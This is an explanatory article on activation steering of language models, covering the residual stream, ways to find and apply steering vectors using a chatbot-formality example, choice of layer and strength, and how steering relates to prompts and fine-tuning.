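# Steering AI through its internal representations instead of through instructions

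## Three ways to direct a language model

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies by repeating that prediction, one piece at a time. There are three ways to change a model's behavior, for example to make it answer customers formally. An instruction changes the input text. Further training changes the weights, the billions of stored numbers that stay fixed while the model is in use. Activation steering changes the intermediate numbers that the model computes between input and output, and leaves the input text and weights unchanged.

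### One token's path through a transformer

Almost all current language models share a design called the transformer. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot, "Can I return these shoes?" The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The last token here is the question mark, and it is the one to follow, because the prediction at the last token decides how the reply begins. (Real chat systems insert a few formatting tokens after it, which change nothing in principle.)

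The model swaps the question mark for an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list at the question mark comes to hold something about returns and shoes. The other part, a small network called an MLP, works on each token's list separately. Both parts add their results to the list and overwrite nothing:

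stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a "communication channel" because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. It is a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it, which is a large part of why an outside addition can have any effect.

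An activation is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. For example, the residual stream at the question mark just before layer 20 is an activation. After the last layer, a step called unembedding turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 40 percent and "Certainly" 5 percent. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Making the chatbot formal means shifting probability from "Sure" to "Certainly" and making similar shifts at every later token.

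### Concepts as directions

Just as three numbers fix a point in a room, the 1,600 numbers of a residual stream in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, fix a point in a space with 1,600 dimensions. A direction in that space specifies how much to raise or lower each number relative to the others. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that high-level concepts are directions in activation space. If it holds for formality, activations from formal text lie further along some direction than activations from casual text, whatever the text is about. Pushing an activation in that direction should then make the continuation more formal.

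The model's structure makes this plausible. Layers take their input from the residual stream through weighted sums, and a weighted sum measures how far an activation extends along one direction. If a concept is stored as a direction, a later layer can therefore detect it in a single step.

Concepts far outnumber dimensions, however. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a second assumption, the superposition hypothesis. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, so a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions overlap somewhat. Steering along one concept's direction may therefore move others a little too.

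The idea that directions can carry meaning is older than transformers. In 2013, researchers found that simple arithmetic on word embeddings could solve analogies. Later work trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Steering is a stronger test because it shows whether changing the activations changes the output. It also doesn't require the full hypothesis to hold. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) relies on the weaker claim that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work, and grants that linearity may not hold uniformly across tasks, layers and models.

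### Making the chatbot formal

The simplest way to direct a language model is with a system prompt, text that the developer places before every conversation, such as "Answer in a formal and courteous tone." The model processes the instruction as tokens, like any other text, and attention carries information from them to the tokens of the reply. Prompting therefore also changes activations, but indirectly, and the results can change with the wording or the order of examples.

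In fine-tuning, the developer collects formal replies and trains the model further, adjusting its weights until such replies become more probable. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. It adds a product *BA* to a layer's weight matrix *W*, where *B* is tall and thin and *A* is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA of rank 8 adjusts 65,536, or 1/256 as many.

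In the third method, the developer runs the model on formal and casual texts, averages the activations for each group at one layer, and subtracts the casual average from the formal one. This gives a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers with one for each dimension of the residual stream. While the model answers the customer, the software multiplies the vector by a chosen steering strength and adds it to the residual stream at that layer. Every later layer then works from the shifted activation. The developer adds no instruction about tone to the conversation and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

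*A Universal Vibe?* (2026) describes steering formality in nine languages with directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of the languages, including Amharic and Georgian, were not used to find the directions. About 90 percent of the steered texts stayed in the intended language, and the rate was highest for steering toward formality. Most of the others switched to English.

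| | System prompt | LoRA fine-tune | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | Input text | Weights, through small added matrices | Residual stream, during each reply |
| Access it needs | Ability to send text | The weights and a training setup, or a provider that offers fine-tuning | Activations at every generation step |
| Can the developer undo it at once? | Yes, by deleting the text | Yes, if the add-on is still separate from the original weights | Yes, by setting the strength to zero |
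| Can a person read it? | Yes | No | Not directly, though the texts behind it, or an SAE feature's label, give a clue |

Access is the main limit on who can use steering. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the method requires "white-box" access, meaning that the user can change the model's internal state at each step of generation. Commercial interfaces generally do not offer this, so in practice steering is available only to people who run open-weight models and to companies that work on their own models. Turning steering off, like removing a prompt, does not fully undo its effects, because the text that the model has already written stays in the conversation and keeps influencing what comes next.

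### Steering as a form of adaptation

Steering grew out of interpretability research, where researchers changed an activation mainly to learn what it did. Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering now belongs with prompting and fine-tuning as a form of model adaptation, which they define as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behavior to meet new requirements. They picture fine-tuning as reshaping a landscape, prompting as moving the starting point, and steering as deflecting the path across it. They rate the methods on eight criteria. A plus means studies commonly demonstrate the quality, a minus means they systematically report a limitation or drawback, and a zero means the evidence is mixed or thin. The steering column covers vectors made by subtracting activations, as in the formality example.

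| Criterion | What it asks | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Is the behavior stable across trials and similar inputs? | 0 | + | + | + |
| Generalization | Does the change carry over to new settings? | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| Specificity | Does unrelated behavior stay the same? | 0 | − | 0 | + |
| Compute efficiency | Is it cheap to set up and run? | + | − | + | + |
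| Data efficiency | Does it work with few examples? | + | − | 0 | + |
| Composability | Can several changes work together? | + | − | + | 0 |
| Usability | Is it easy to apply and evaluate? | + | − | − | 0 |
| Reversibility | Can the user remove it without lasting effects? | + | − | + | + |

On these ratings, steering differs from LoRA in its specificity and in how little data it needs, but not in reversibility. Steering's plus for reliability applies only to inputs that resemble the ones used to make the vector. Its plus for specificity draws on work in which steering lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 2 to 4 percent. That result gives little indication of whether a model steered toward formality also becomes, for example, more deferential, and Ostermann and colleagues list such side effects as an open problem. They call their ratings "indicative rather than definitive"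 because they based them on other people's results, not a new head-to-head test.

They base their advice on where each method acts. They recommend changing the weights for behavior that should be permanent and apply everywhere, prompting for quick and exploratory work, and steering for changes that are temporary or depend on context.

### Where steering came from

Researchers first used a version of this idea in image generation. By 2016 they could make a generated face smile by moving the model's internal representation of it along a "smile" direction. A 2017 text model had a single unit that tracked sentiment, and fixing that unit's value pushed the model's writing toward praise or complaint. By 2022 researchers were steering language models with added vectors, but they had to run a separate numerical optimization to find each one.

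In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) removed that step. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", records the activations at one layer and subtracts one set from the other. It then adds the scaled difference to the model's activations as it processes other text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult. With the vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." The printed examples are the best of three attempts. At the most effective layer, a wedding vector raised the share of GPT-2-XL's texts that mentioned weddings from about 2 percent to more than 90. Turner and colleagues were surprised that the method worked at all, because the model had not been trained to have one run's activations added to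 another's.

Later that year, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the wider field in *Representation Engineering*. Neuroscientists can explain thought through connections among single neurons or through patterns of activity across whole populations, and the paper applied the second approach to language models. They define representation engineering as reading, which means finding where a model represents a concept and monitoring it, and control, which means changing it. Some of their control methods also train the model, so the term covers more than steering. They mostly studied safety topics, such as honesty and the avoidance of power-seeking. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, they reported a gain of 18.1 percentage points over the same model without intervention.

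Anthropic introduced steering to the public in May 2024. Templeton and colleagues had trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. For 24 hours, Anthropic let anyone talk to a version of the model with that feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), when a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

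Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" and distinguished it from both a system prompt and fine-tuning. That description fits where the change was made better than what it did, since the bridge appeared in most replies whether or not it was relevant. The demonstration did show that a direction found inside a large commercial model could dominate its replies. Anthropic suggested that the same technique could adjust features linked to deception or dangerous code. Templeton and colleagues were more cautious about those features, pointing out that a feature for lying may reflect knowledge about lies rather than actual lying.

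### What made it attractive

The most immediate attraction of activation addition was that it needs no training, so it runs on any machine that can run the model. Turner and colleagues also found most of their example pairs in minutes. They did not expect the method to replace fine-tuning, and doubted that it could teach a model a new skill.

Steering also seemed to offer finer control than prompting. Its strength can take any value, so a developer who wants slightly more formal replies can increase it slightly, whereas a word is either in a prompt or not. Turner and colleagues also hoped that steering would produce behavior that no prompt could. They argued that a model that has learned from eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may treat eloquent mathematics as too improbable to write under any prompt, even though it contains the mechanisms for both eloquence and mathematics. Adding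 vectors might activate both at once. Results since then have been more modest, and Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) report in *Steer Like the LLM* that activation steering often does worse than prompting.

Steering appealed to safety researchers mainly because it does not depend on the model following instructions. A system prompt works only if the model follows it, and a later user message can counteract it. Seeing a model follow a written rule also does not show what it would do without the rule. A steering vector is added directly to the model's internal activations. Zou and colleagues hoped to use this kind of access to a model's internals to detect whether it was lying and to change whether it lied.

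## How a steering direction is found and applied

A developer who wants formal replies needs a direction in activation space that corresponds to formality, and a rule for moving activations along it. A toy model whose activations have only three numbers is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that two formal texts produce the activations (4, 5, 1) and (2, 5, 1) at some layer, and that two casual texts produce (0, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1). Suppose also that the last number tracks how much a text sounds like a complaint. (Concepts in real models rarely line up with single numbers like this.)

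### Subtracting averages

The formal activations average (3, 5, 1) and the casual ones average (0, 1, 1). Subtracting the casual average from the formal one gives the difference in means, (3, 4, 0). The complaint number cancels because it is the same in both averages. This is why the developer compares matched groups instead of just averaging formal texts. The vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by that length gives the unit vector *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which points in the same direction.

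The developer also has to decide what counts as text without the trait. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) build each vector from 500 responses that show a trait and 500 comparison texts, which are either responses with the opposite trait or text the model writes from an empty prompt. If the trait is formality, comparing with casual text gives a direction from casual to formal. Random text from an empty prompt is easier to produce, but the direction then also captures anything else that distinguishes the formal examples, such as business topics.

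Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Nina Rimsky and colleagues developed, makes the two groups match almost word for word. Im and Li (2025) describe the method in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. Each pair consists of two copies of a multiple-choice question, one ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behavior and the other ending in the other letter. A formality question might offer "Certainly, madam" as A and "Yep, no problem" as B. The software subtracts one copy's activation from the other's and averages the differences over many questions to get the steering vector. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) shuffle the order of the options in *SteeringSafety* so that the vector doesn't represent a preference for the letter A.

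Im and Li prove that the difference in means is the best single vector for carrying activations without the trait onto their partners with it. If *h*₊ and *h*₋ are the two activations in a pair, they look for the *v* that minimizes the average of

‖*h*₊ − (*h*₋ + *v*)‖²

The best steering vector on average is the mean of *h*₊ − *h*₋, for the same reason that the mean of a set of numbers has the smallest average squared distance to them. The theorem is about activations, so it doesn't guarantee that the model's text will become formal. Im and Li also point out that the best vector on average can be a poor one for an individual input.

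### Components, probes and features

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, so the result depends heavily on which activations the developer includes. Siu and colleagues apply it to examples with and without the trait together. For all four activations in the example, this gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), exactly the direction of the difference in means, because the gap between formal and casual is the largest source of variation in the set. *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), applies PCA only to the examples that have the trait. For the two formal activations, this gives (1, 0, 0), which describes how formal texts differ from one another.

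PCA can also use the differences within pairs, but the result then depends on how the examples are paired. Pairing them in the order listed gives differences of (4, 5, 0) and (2, 3, 0), which vary along (0.71, 0.71, 0), close to *u*. Swapping the partners gives (4, 3, 0) and (2, 5, 0), which vary along (0.71, −0.71, 0), almost at right angles to *u*. The difference in means is (3, 4, 0) either way. Im and Li explain the weakness with an ideal case in which every pair differs by the same vector. Averaging recovers that vector, while PCA finds no variation and so gives no direction.

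Linear artificial tomography (LAT), from Zou and colleagues, pairs activations at random without using their labels, scales each pair's difference to length 1 and applies PCA to the results. Many of the pairs match a formal text with a casual one, in either order, so their differences point both ways along the formality direction and PCA can detect the spread. PCA can just as easily detect some other contrast in the texts. Both PCA and LAT identify a line but not which end of it is formal, so the developer still needs some labeled examples to choose the sign.

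A linear probe learns a vector *w* such that *h*·*w*, which measures how far the activation extends along *w*, predicts whether the text has the trait. The developer then steers with *w*. In the example, the probe that leaves the widest gap between the groups points along (0.55, 0.83, 0), close to *u*. This direction depends only on the closest two activations from opposite groups, (2, 5, 1) and (0, 2, 1), because a classifier is trained to find the boundary between the groups, not the typical formal text. The length of *w* is also not a reliable guide to how strongly to steer. In AxBench, probes ranked near the top at detecting concepts but near the bottom at steering.

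Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions without labeled examples. Each feature has an encoder vector that measures how active it is and a decoder vector that the SAE adds when it rebuilds the activation from its features. Steering uses the decoder vector. The developer has to find a formality feature among thousands or millions, usually through labels that another language model has written. Wu, Arora and colleagues also tried choosing the feature that best separated labeled examples, which improved detection but not steering.

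A decoder vector may also activate features other than its own. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, fit a linear formula that predicts how each feature responds to a steering vector. They use it to design vectors that raise one chosen feature and disturb the others less. On a test of steering toward weddings, solving the formula exactly scored only 0.06, while a simpler rule that takes the target feature's column of the formula and subtracts a correction scored 0.54.

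### Training the vector

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains the model itself, can also find a steering vector. The developer freezes the weights, adds a vector to the activations and adjusts only that vector until the desired replies become probable. *ChainSearch* (2026) gives the plainest version:

*v*\* = argmin over *v* of Σᵢ *L*(*M*(*h*ᵢ + *v*), *a*ᵢ)

Here *M* is the frozen model, *h*ᵢ is the activation for example *i*, *a*ᵢ is the desired text, and *L* is the average negative log-probability of that text's tokens. For formality, the input is a set of prompts with formal replies. A low loss means that a given answer is probable after a fixed opening, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will produce such an answer by itself. *ChainSearch* therefore tests each vector again on responses the model generates from the start.

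Wu, Arora and colleagues combine this kind of training with a probe in a method called ReFT-r1. For formality, the method trains a single vector *w* both to detect formal text and to make the model produce it. The method scores each token by *h*·*w*, counting negative scores as zero. During training, the software multiplies *w* by the average of the few highest scores in the text and adds the result to every activation. A penalty on the remaining scores helps keep them low for unrelated tokens.

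Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train on preferences between replies, with a method called reference-free preference steering (RePS). Each example has an instruction, an ordinary reply *y* and a reply *y*ᶜ that shows the trait. With the vector added, training increases

Δ⁺ = (β / |*y*ᶜ|) log *p*(*y*ᶜ) − (1 / |*y*|) log *p*(*y*)

where |*y*| is the number of tokens in the reply. The factor β gives the formal reply more weight if the unsteered model considers it unlikely. Another term does the reverse: it removes the vector's direction from the activations and rewards the model for preferring the ordinary reply. The same vector thus learns to turn the trait on and off.

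An older method, BiPO, also trained in both directions, but it compared the steered model's probabilities with the original model's, which tends to keep the two sets of probabilities close. Wu, Yu and colleagues drop that comparison because steering is often meant to produce replies that would be very improbable for the original model, such as programming advice that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. They also vary the steering strength at random during training, and report that this makes training considerably more stable.

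RePS used 72 pairs of replies per concept, but the sum in the *ChainSearch* formula can have as few as one term, in which case training looks for a vector that makes one particular reply likely after one particular prompt. This requires almost no data, but if that reply is a formal message about shoe returns that is also short and polite, the objective can't separate formality from length, politeness or topic. Many vectors could fit the example equally well, so the developer has to check the result on other prompts before calling it a formality vector. *COLD-Steer* (2026) argues that trained vectors generally need repeated passes over the data, and many labeled examples to work on new inputs. It instead estimates how a single learning step on a few examples would change the activations, and applies that change directly.

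### Which activations to start from

To extract a direction from recorded activations, researchers must choose which texts to run through the model and which tokens to read activations from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested how much these choices matter by varying the source activations while keeping the intervention the same. They steered three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters toward four kinds of behavior: mentioning a given thing such as coffee, writing in a given style, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. An automatic judge counted a reply as a success only if it showed the behavior and was readable.

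Ye and colleagues read activations from instructions and questions without a reply, from the same texts with a reply that showed the behavior, or from replies alone. They used either the last token's activation or the average over all tokens. The table gives the average success rate across the three models.

| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 48% | 33% |
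| Instruction, question and reply | 25% | 43% |
| Reply alone | 22% | 20% |

Vectors taken from replies alone were the weakest, even though the replies openly displayed the behavior. The strongest came from the last token before the reply, when the model has processed the instruction and is about to act on it. Ye and colleagues call this point the execution boundary. For all three models, their best source combined an instruction, three worked examples, and a reply that broke off just before the behavior. For a vector about dogs, one such reply ended, "During the week, I feel less stressed with my".

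These texts contain an explicit instruction and the replies alone do not, so the vector might just carry the instruction. A test with tasks such as giving a word's opposite makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Prompts with worked examples but no instruction still gave far better vectors, when read just before the answer, than completed question-and-answer texts did. The comparison is imperfect because the completed texts had no worked examples and Ye and colleagues averaged over those texts' tokens.

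The results also help explain why averaging over formal replies sometimes works. Midway through a formal reply, the model is still preparing the next formal word, so the average includes some of the useful signal. Ye and colleagues tested this by removing the execution-boundary direction from vectors built from replies. Success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points for vectors built from text that included the instruction, and by 3 to 7 points for vectors built from replies alone, which had a lower success rate to begin with.

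Activations at the boundary also contain the question and the format of the conversation. To remove these, Ye and colleagues run the same final question and unfinished reply without the instruction or examples, then subtract the resulting activation. For formality, a developer would subtract the activation for "Can I return these shoes?" from the activation for the same question with an instruction to answer formally. On Gemma-2-9B, one of Google's open-weight models, averaged vectors had a success rate of 86 percent with this "tail subtraction," compared with 60 percent with ordinary negative examples and 29 percent with no subtraction. PCA vectors also reached 86 percent with tail subtraction, and on the other two models they beat averaged vectors by only 4 to 5 points. With tail subtraction, the choice between averaging and PCA therefore matters much less than the earlier examples might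 suggest.

The success rates are somewhat inflated because Ye and colleagues report the best result over many layers and strengths. In a check with separate validation and test questions, activations from just before the reply still worked better than activations averaged over replies alone. An earlier study of personality traits reached a different conclusion about source texts, so the finding may not hold for every behavior.

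### Changing an activation along the direction

Suppose a customer's message gives the activation *h* = (1, 2, 2). Its component along the formality direction is *h*·*u* = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The developer can change that component in several ways, all of which leave the complaint number at 2.

| Operation | Formula | New activation | New component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 units | *h* + 5*u* | (4, 6, 2) | 7.2 |
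| Ablate | *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u* | (−0.32, 0.24, 2) | 0 |
| Ablate and reset to the casual mean | *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u* + 0.8*u* | (0.16, 0.88, 2) | 0.8 |
| Clamp to the formal mean | *h* + (5.8 − *h*·*u*)*u* | (3.16, 4.88, 2) | 5.8 |

Addition moves every activation the same distance, however formal the text already is. The formal example (4, 5, 1) has a component of 6.4, and adding 5 units takes it to 11.4, well beyond anything in the data. Clamping sets the component to the same value for every activation, so it raises the component for casual text and slightly lowers it for text that is already very formal. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) combines the two by adding the vector and then limiting the component to a set range. When Templeton and colleagues made Claude talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, they clamped how active an SAE feature was, as measured by its encoder, whereas the formula above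 fixes the component along a vector.

Ablation sets the component to zero, which is not necessarily neutral. The casual texts have an average component of 0.8, so ablation makes the activation less formal than ordinary casual text. Affine ablation sets the component to that average instead. RePS removes the component only if it is positive. Subtracting the vector is a stronger intervention than ablation. For example, *h* − 5*u* gives (−2, −2, 2), whose component of −2.8 pushes the model toward casual language. Ablation at one layer may not last, because later layers can add the component back. Siu and colleagues therefore include a method that ablates at the input of every layer and at the output of every attention and MLP part. A suitable change to the weights can have the same effect.

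Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, criticize moving all of an activation's numbers together, since some help with a task and others hurt. Their method, AUSteer, measures how consistently each number is higher or lower in the examples with the trait. It then selects at most 100 numbers and adds to each a fixed fraction of its current value, giving *x* + γ*x*. In the toy example, the first two numbers are higher in every formal text and the complaint number never differs. With γ = 0.5, scaling the first two changes the activation from (1, 2, 2) to (1.5, 3, 2). The size of the change adapts to each input, but a number that is zero stays at zero.

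Feng and colleagues support the approach with a test on yes-or-no questions. Steering a single number in one attention head gave 74.5 percent accuracy, compared with 73.7 percent for the better of two methods that steered the whole head. The steered number was the best of about 32 they tried, so chance may account for some of the gain.

A large addition also lengthens the activation, from 3 to about 7.5 in the example. *A Coin Flip Per Token* restores the original length by shrinking the whole activation, which turns (4, 6, 2) into about (1.6, 2.4, 0.8). The component along *u* is then only 2.9, and the complaint number has fallen from 2 to 0.8. Even without this step, transformers normalize an activation's length before each attention and MLP part processes it, so a large addition in one direction always makes the other components relatively smaller.

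Conditional steering first checks whether to intervene. In the version Siu and colleagues adapted from a method called CAST, the software compares the prompt's activation with a condition vector and steers only if their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, exceeds a threshold. Suppose the shop wants formal replies only to complaints, and uses the condition vector (0, 0, 1) with a threshold of 0.5. The activation (1, 2, 2) has a cosine similarity of 2/3, so the software adds the formality vector. The activation (1, 2, 0) has a similarity of 0, so the software leaves it unchanged. The condition vector can point in a different direction from the steering vector, and the developer can combine the condition with any of the operations in the table. Conditional steering is meant to limit side effects, but how well it works depends on how well the threshold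 separates the intended inputs from the rest.

### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Steering too early can fail because the model has not yet formed the concept, and steering too late leaves little computation for the change to affect. Most researchers therefore search the middle of the network. Siu and colleagues test every second layer between 25 and 80 percent of the model's depth and keep the one that performs best on validation data. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering in middle to late layers made the top-ranked next tokens relate more clearly to the chosen concept.

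Probes can help in choosing which layer to steer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes steering at layer 40 because it was in the middle of a range where a probe was consistently accurate and half the network still came after it. Probe accuracy is a poor predictor of steering success, however, so this is only a starting point. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports better results from applying SAE features to a 70-billion-parameter model at layer 33, although the SAE had learned them at layer 50. The paper suggests this is because an earlier intervention leaves more layers to process the change, and acknowledges that choosing a layer because it gave favorable results could bias the findings.

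Most methods act on the residual stream within a layer. Some act on individual attention heads, and *DISCO* (2025) steers the queries and values inside them. Queries help determine which earlier tokens a head attends to, and values are the information it copies from those tokens.

The developer must also choose which tokens to steer. Ye and colleagues add the vector only while the model generates its reply. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add it at every token of the prompt. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) also trains vectors for prompt tokens only, and learns the strength along with the vector. Steering the prompt can still affect the reply because attention carries information from the prompt to later tokens. Steering every generated token keeps applying the vector throughout the reply, but the changes can accumulate and make the text repetitive, according to *A Coin Flip Per Token*.

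### Choosing the strength

The effect of a strength setting depends on the length of the vector it multiplies. In the toy example, a strength of 1 with the difference in means is the same as a strength of 5 with the unit vector. Im and Li try multipliers from 0.5 to 3 on vectors that include the difference in means at its natural length, while Siu and colleagues try whole numbers from −3 to 3 on unit vectors. AxBench adjusts for scale by multiplying its setting by the highest activation that the concept reaches in a set of texts. If a model's activations are hundreds of units long, adding 3 units will do very little, so a weak result may be due to the range of strengths tested rather than the direction.

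Increasing the steering strength can make a given word less likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which steering raises each token's score at its own fixed rate. If *p* is a token's probability and *m* its rate, the probability changes at the rate *p*(*m* − *m̄*), where *m̄* is the average rate over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. As strength increases, faster-rising tokens gain probability and pull the average up. Once *m̄* passes a token's own rate, that token's probability starts to fall.

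Suppose "Sure", "Certainly" and "Esteemed" have rates of 0, 1 and 2, and initial probabilities of 90, 9.9 and 0.1 percent. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*p*′), which measures how far the steered probabilities *p*′ have moved from the original probabilities *p*.

| Strength | "Sure" | "Certainly" | "Esteemed" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
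| 1 | 76% | 23% | 0.6% | 0.06 |
| 3 | 27% | 60% | 12% | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.4% | 20% | 80% | 4.71 |

A strength of 3 gives the natural formal reply. At 6, the model nearly always outputs the most extreme word. Taimeskhanov and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in real language models. In tests on eleven models, they also found that steering in either direction made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Their theory implies that, at small strengths, this damage grows roughly with the square of the strength. At very high strengths, the steering vector is so much larger than the rest of the activation that the output no longer depends on the prompt.

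They recommend first finding the strength at which the output clearly breaks down, then searching below it for the strength that produces the most of the trait within a fixed loss of quality. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) similarly uses the largest strength that keeps the KL divergence for the next token below a threshold, but chooses it during generation. Before deployment, Siu and colleagues measure how much each combination of layer and strength changes the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions, and reject any combination with an average KL divergence above 0.1. For one method and model, no combination passed. Removing this limit made some kinds of steering more effective, but often more than doubled the unintended changes.

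A filter like this suits behaviors that should appear only on certain inputs, but formality should change almost every reply, including replies to ordinary instructions. If the toy table described those replies, a limit of 0.1 would allow a strength of 1, at which the model still usually says "Sure", but reject the strength of 3 that makes it formal. A developer steering for formality would do better to limit changes in something that tone should not affect, such as accuracy.

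## What steering shares with prompts and weight changes

Prompts, steering vectors and weight changes all work by changing the activations from which the model computes its next token. Sometimes a weight change can exactly reproduce the effect of a steering vector. For example, a developer can take the vector that makes the shop's chatbot formal and write it into the weights, and the new model will give the same probabilities as the steered one without any steering software.

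### A fixed vector is a bias

The MLP in each layer ends with a matrix multiplication. It turns an internal list of numbers, *a*, into its output using a weight matrix *W* and, in some models, a bias *b*, a list of numbers that it adds whatever the input. Adding a steering vector *v* at strength *s* gives

(*Wa* + *b*) + *sv* = *Wa* + (*b* + *sv*)

The left side is a steered model, and the right side is an unsteered model with a different bias that gives the same result for every input. Since the model adds each layer's output to the residual stream, the software can steer either the output or the stream just after it, with the same effect. Many current models have no bias here, so the developer has to add one, with one number per dimension of the stream. The identity also holds only if the steering strength is the same at every token. A developer who steers only the reply can't use a bias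 instead, because the bias would also act on the customer's question.

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trains added bias vectors on MATH, a set of competition problems, and leaves all the original weights unchanged. The vectors raised the MATH scores of four base models from 1.5 to 51.4 percent, 28.7 to 65.3 percent, 0.8 to 22.1 percent, and 32.5 to 50.8 percent. Full fine-tuning scored 2 to 5 points higher than the vectors on three of the models and 7 points lower on the other. A few thousand numbers per layer were enough for most of the improvement, which suggests that much of this training strengthens abilities the models already have.

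### Ablation is a projection

Ablating a unit vector *u* from a layer's output *y* gives *y* − (*y*·*u*)*u*, which equals *Py*, where *P* = *I* − *uu*ᵀ and *I* is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. *P* is called a projection matrix. Applying it to the layer's output gives

*P*(*Wa* + *b*) = (*PW*)*a* + *Pb*

so multiplying the weights and bias by *P* once has the same effect as ablating the output at every token. For the toy formality direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the rows of *P* are (0.64, −0.48, 0), (−0.48, 0.36, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying *P* by the activation (1, 2, 2) gives (−0.32, 0.24, 2), the same result as ablating it directly.

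This edit covers only what one layer adds. To keep the direction out of the stream entirely, the developer multiplies everything that writes to the stream by *P*: the embeddings, the output matrices of every attention part and MLP, and any biases. Every term in the running total then has a formality component of zero, so the total does too.

### When the strength depends on the activation

Suppose the software pushes along a fixed direction *u*, but calculates the strength at each token as *c*·*a*, a weighted sum of the MLP's internal numbers. Then

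*Wa* + (*c*·*a*)*u* = (*W* + *uc*ᵀ)*a*

The added matrix *uc*ᵀ has rank one, meaning that each of its columns is a multiple of the same vector. The product *BA* that a rank-1 LoRA adds has the same form, so a rank-1 LoRA on this matrix is a steering vector whose strength varies linearly with the input. A rank-8 LoRA is the sum of eight of these. Ablation also adds a matrix of this form, since *PW* = *W* − *u*(*u*ᵀ*W*).

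Conditional steering does not fit, because a threshold is not linear, but it resembles a single MLP neuron. A neuron passes a weighted sum of its input through a nonlinear function, multiplies a fixed vector by the result, and adds the product to the residual stream. For this reason, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron "a context-gated steering vector". They found that adding neurons' output vectors steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did.

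A fixed vector has a strict limit. It moves all activations equally, so the difference between any two of them stays the same:

(*h*₁ + *v*) − (*h*₂ + *v*) = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Suppose the shop wants formal replies to complaints and casual replies to compliments. A fixed formality vector pushes both toward formality. A rank-one weight change can push replies to complaints harder, but only along that one direction. General fine-tuning can push replies to complaints toward formality and replies to compliments toward warmth, and can also change which earlier tokens the model attends to.

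The limit applies to the activations at the steered layer, but the effect on the text can be far less uniform. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer toward one task but whose sum steers toward an unrelated one. The later layers must be responding to the same direction in highly nonlinear ways.

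The subtraction behind difference in means also works on weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes one copy of a model toward a behavior and another toward its opposite, subtracts one set of weight changes from the other, and adds the result to the original model. In tests on sycophancy and misalignment, the resulting behavior often carried over to new kinds of input better than it did with activation steering, before either method reduced general abilities. The method is about as simple to apply as activation steering, but the weight difference is not limited to one direction.

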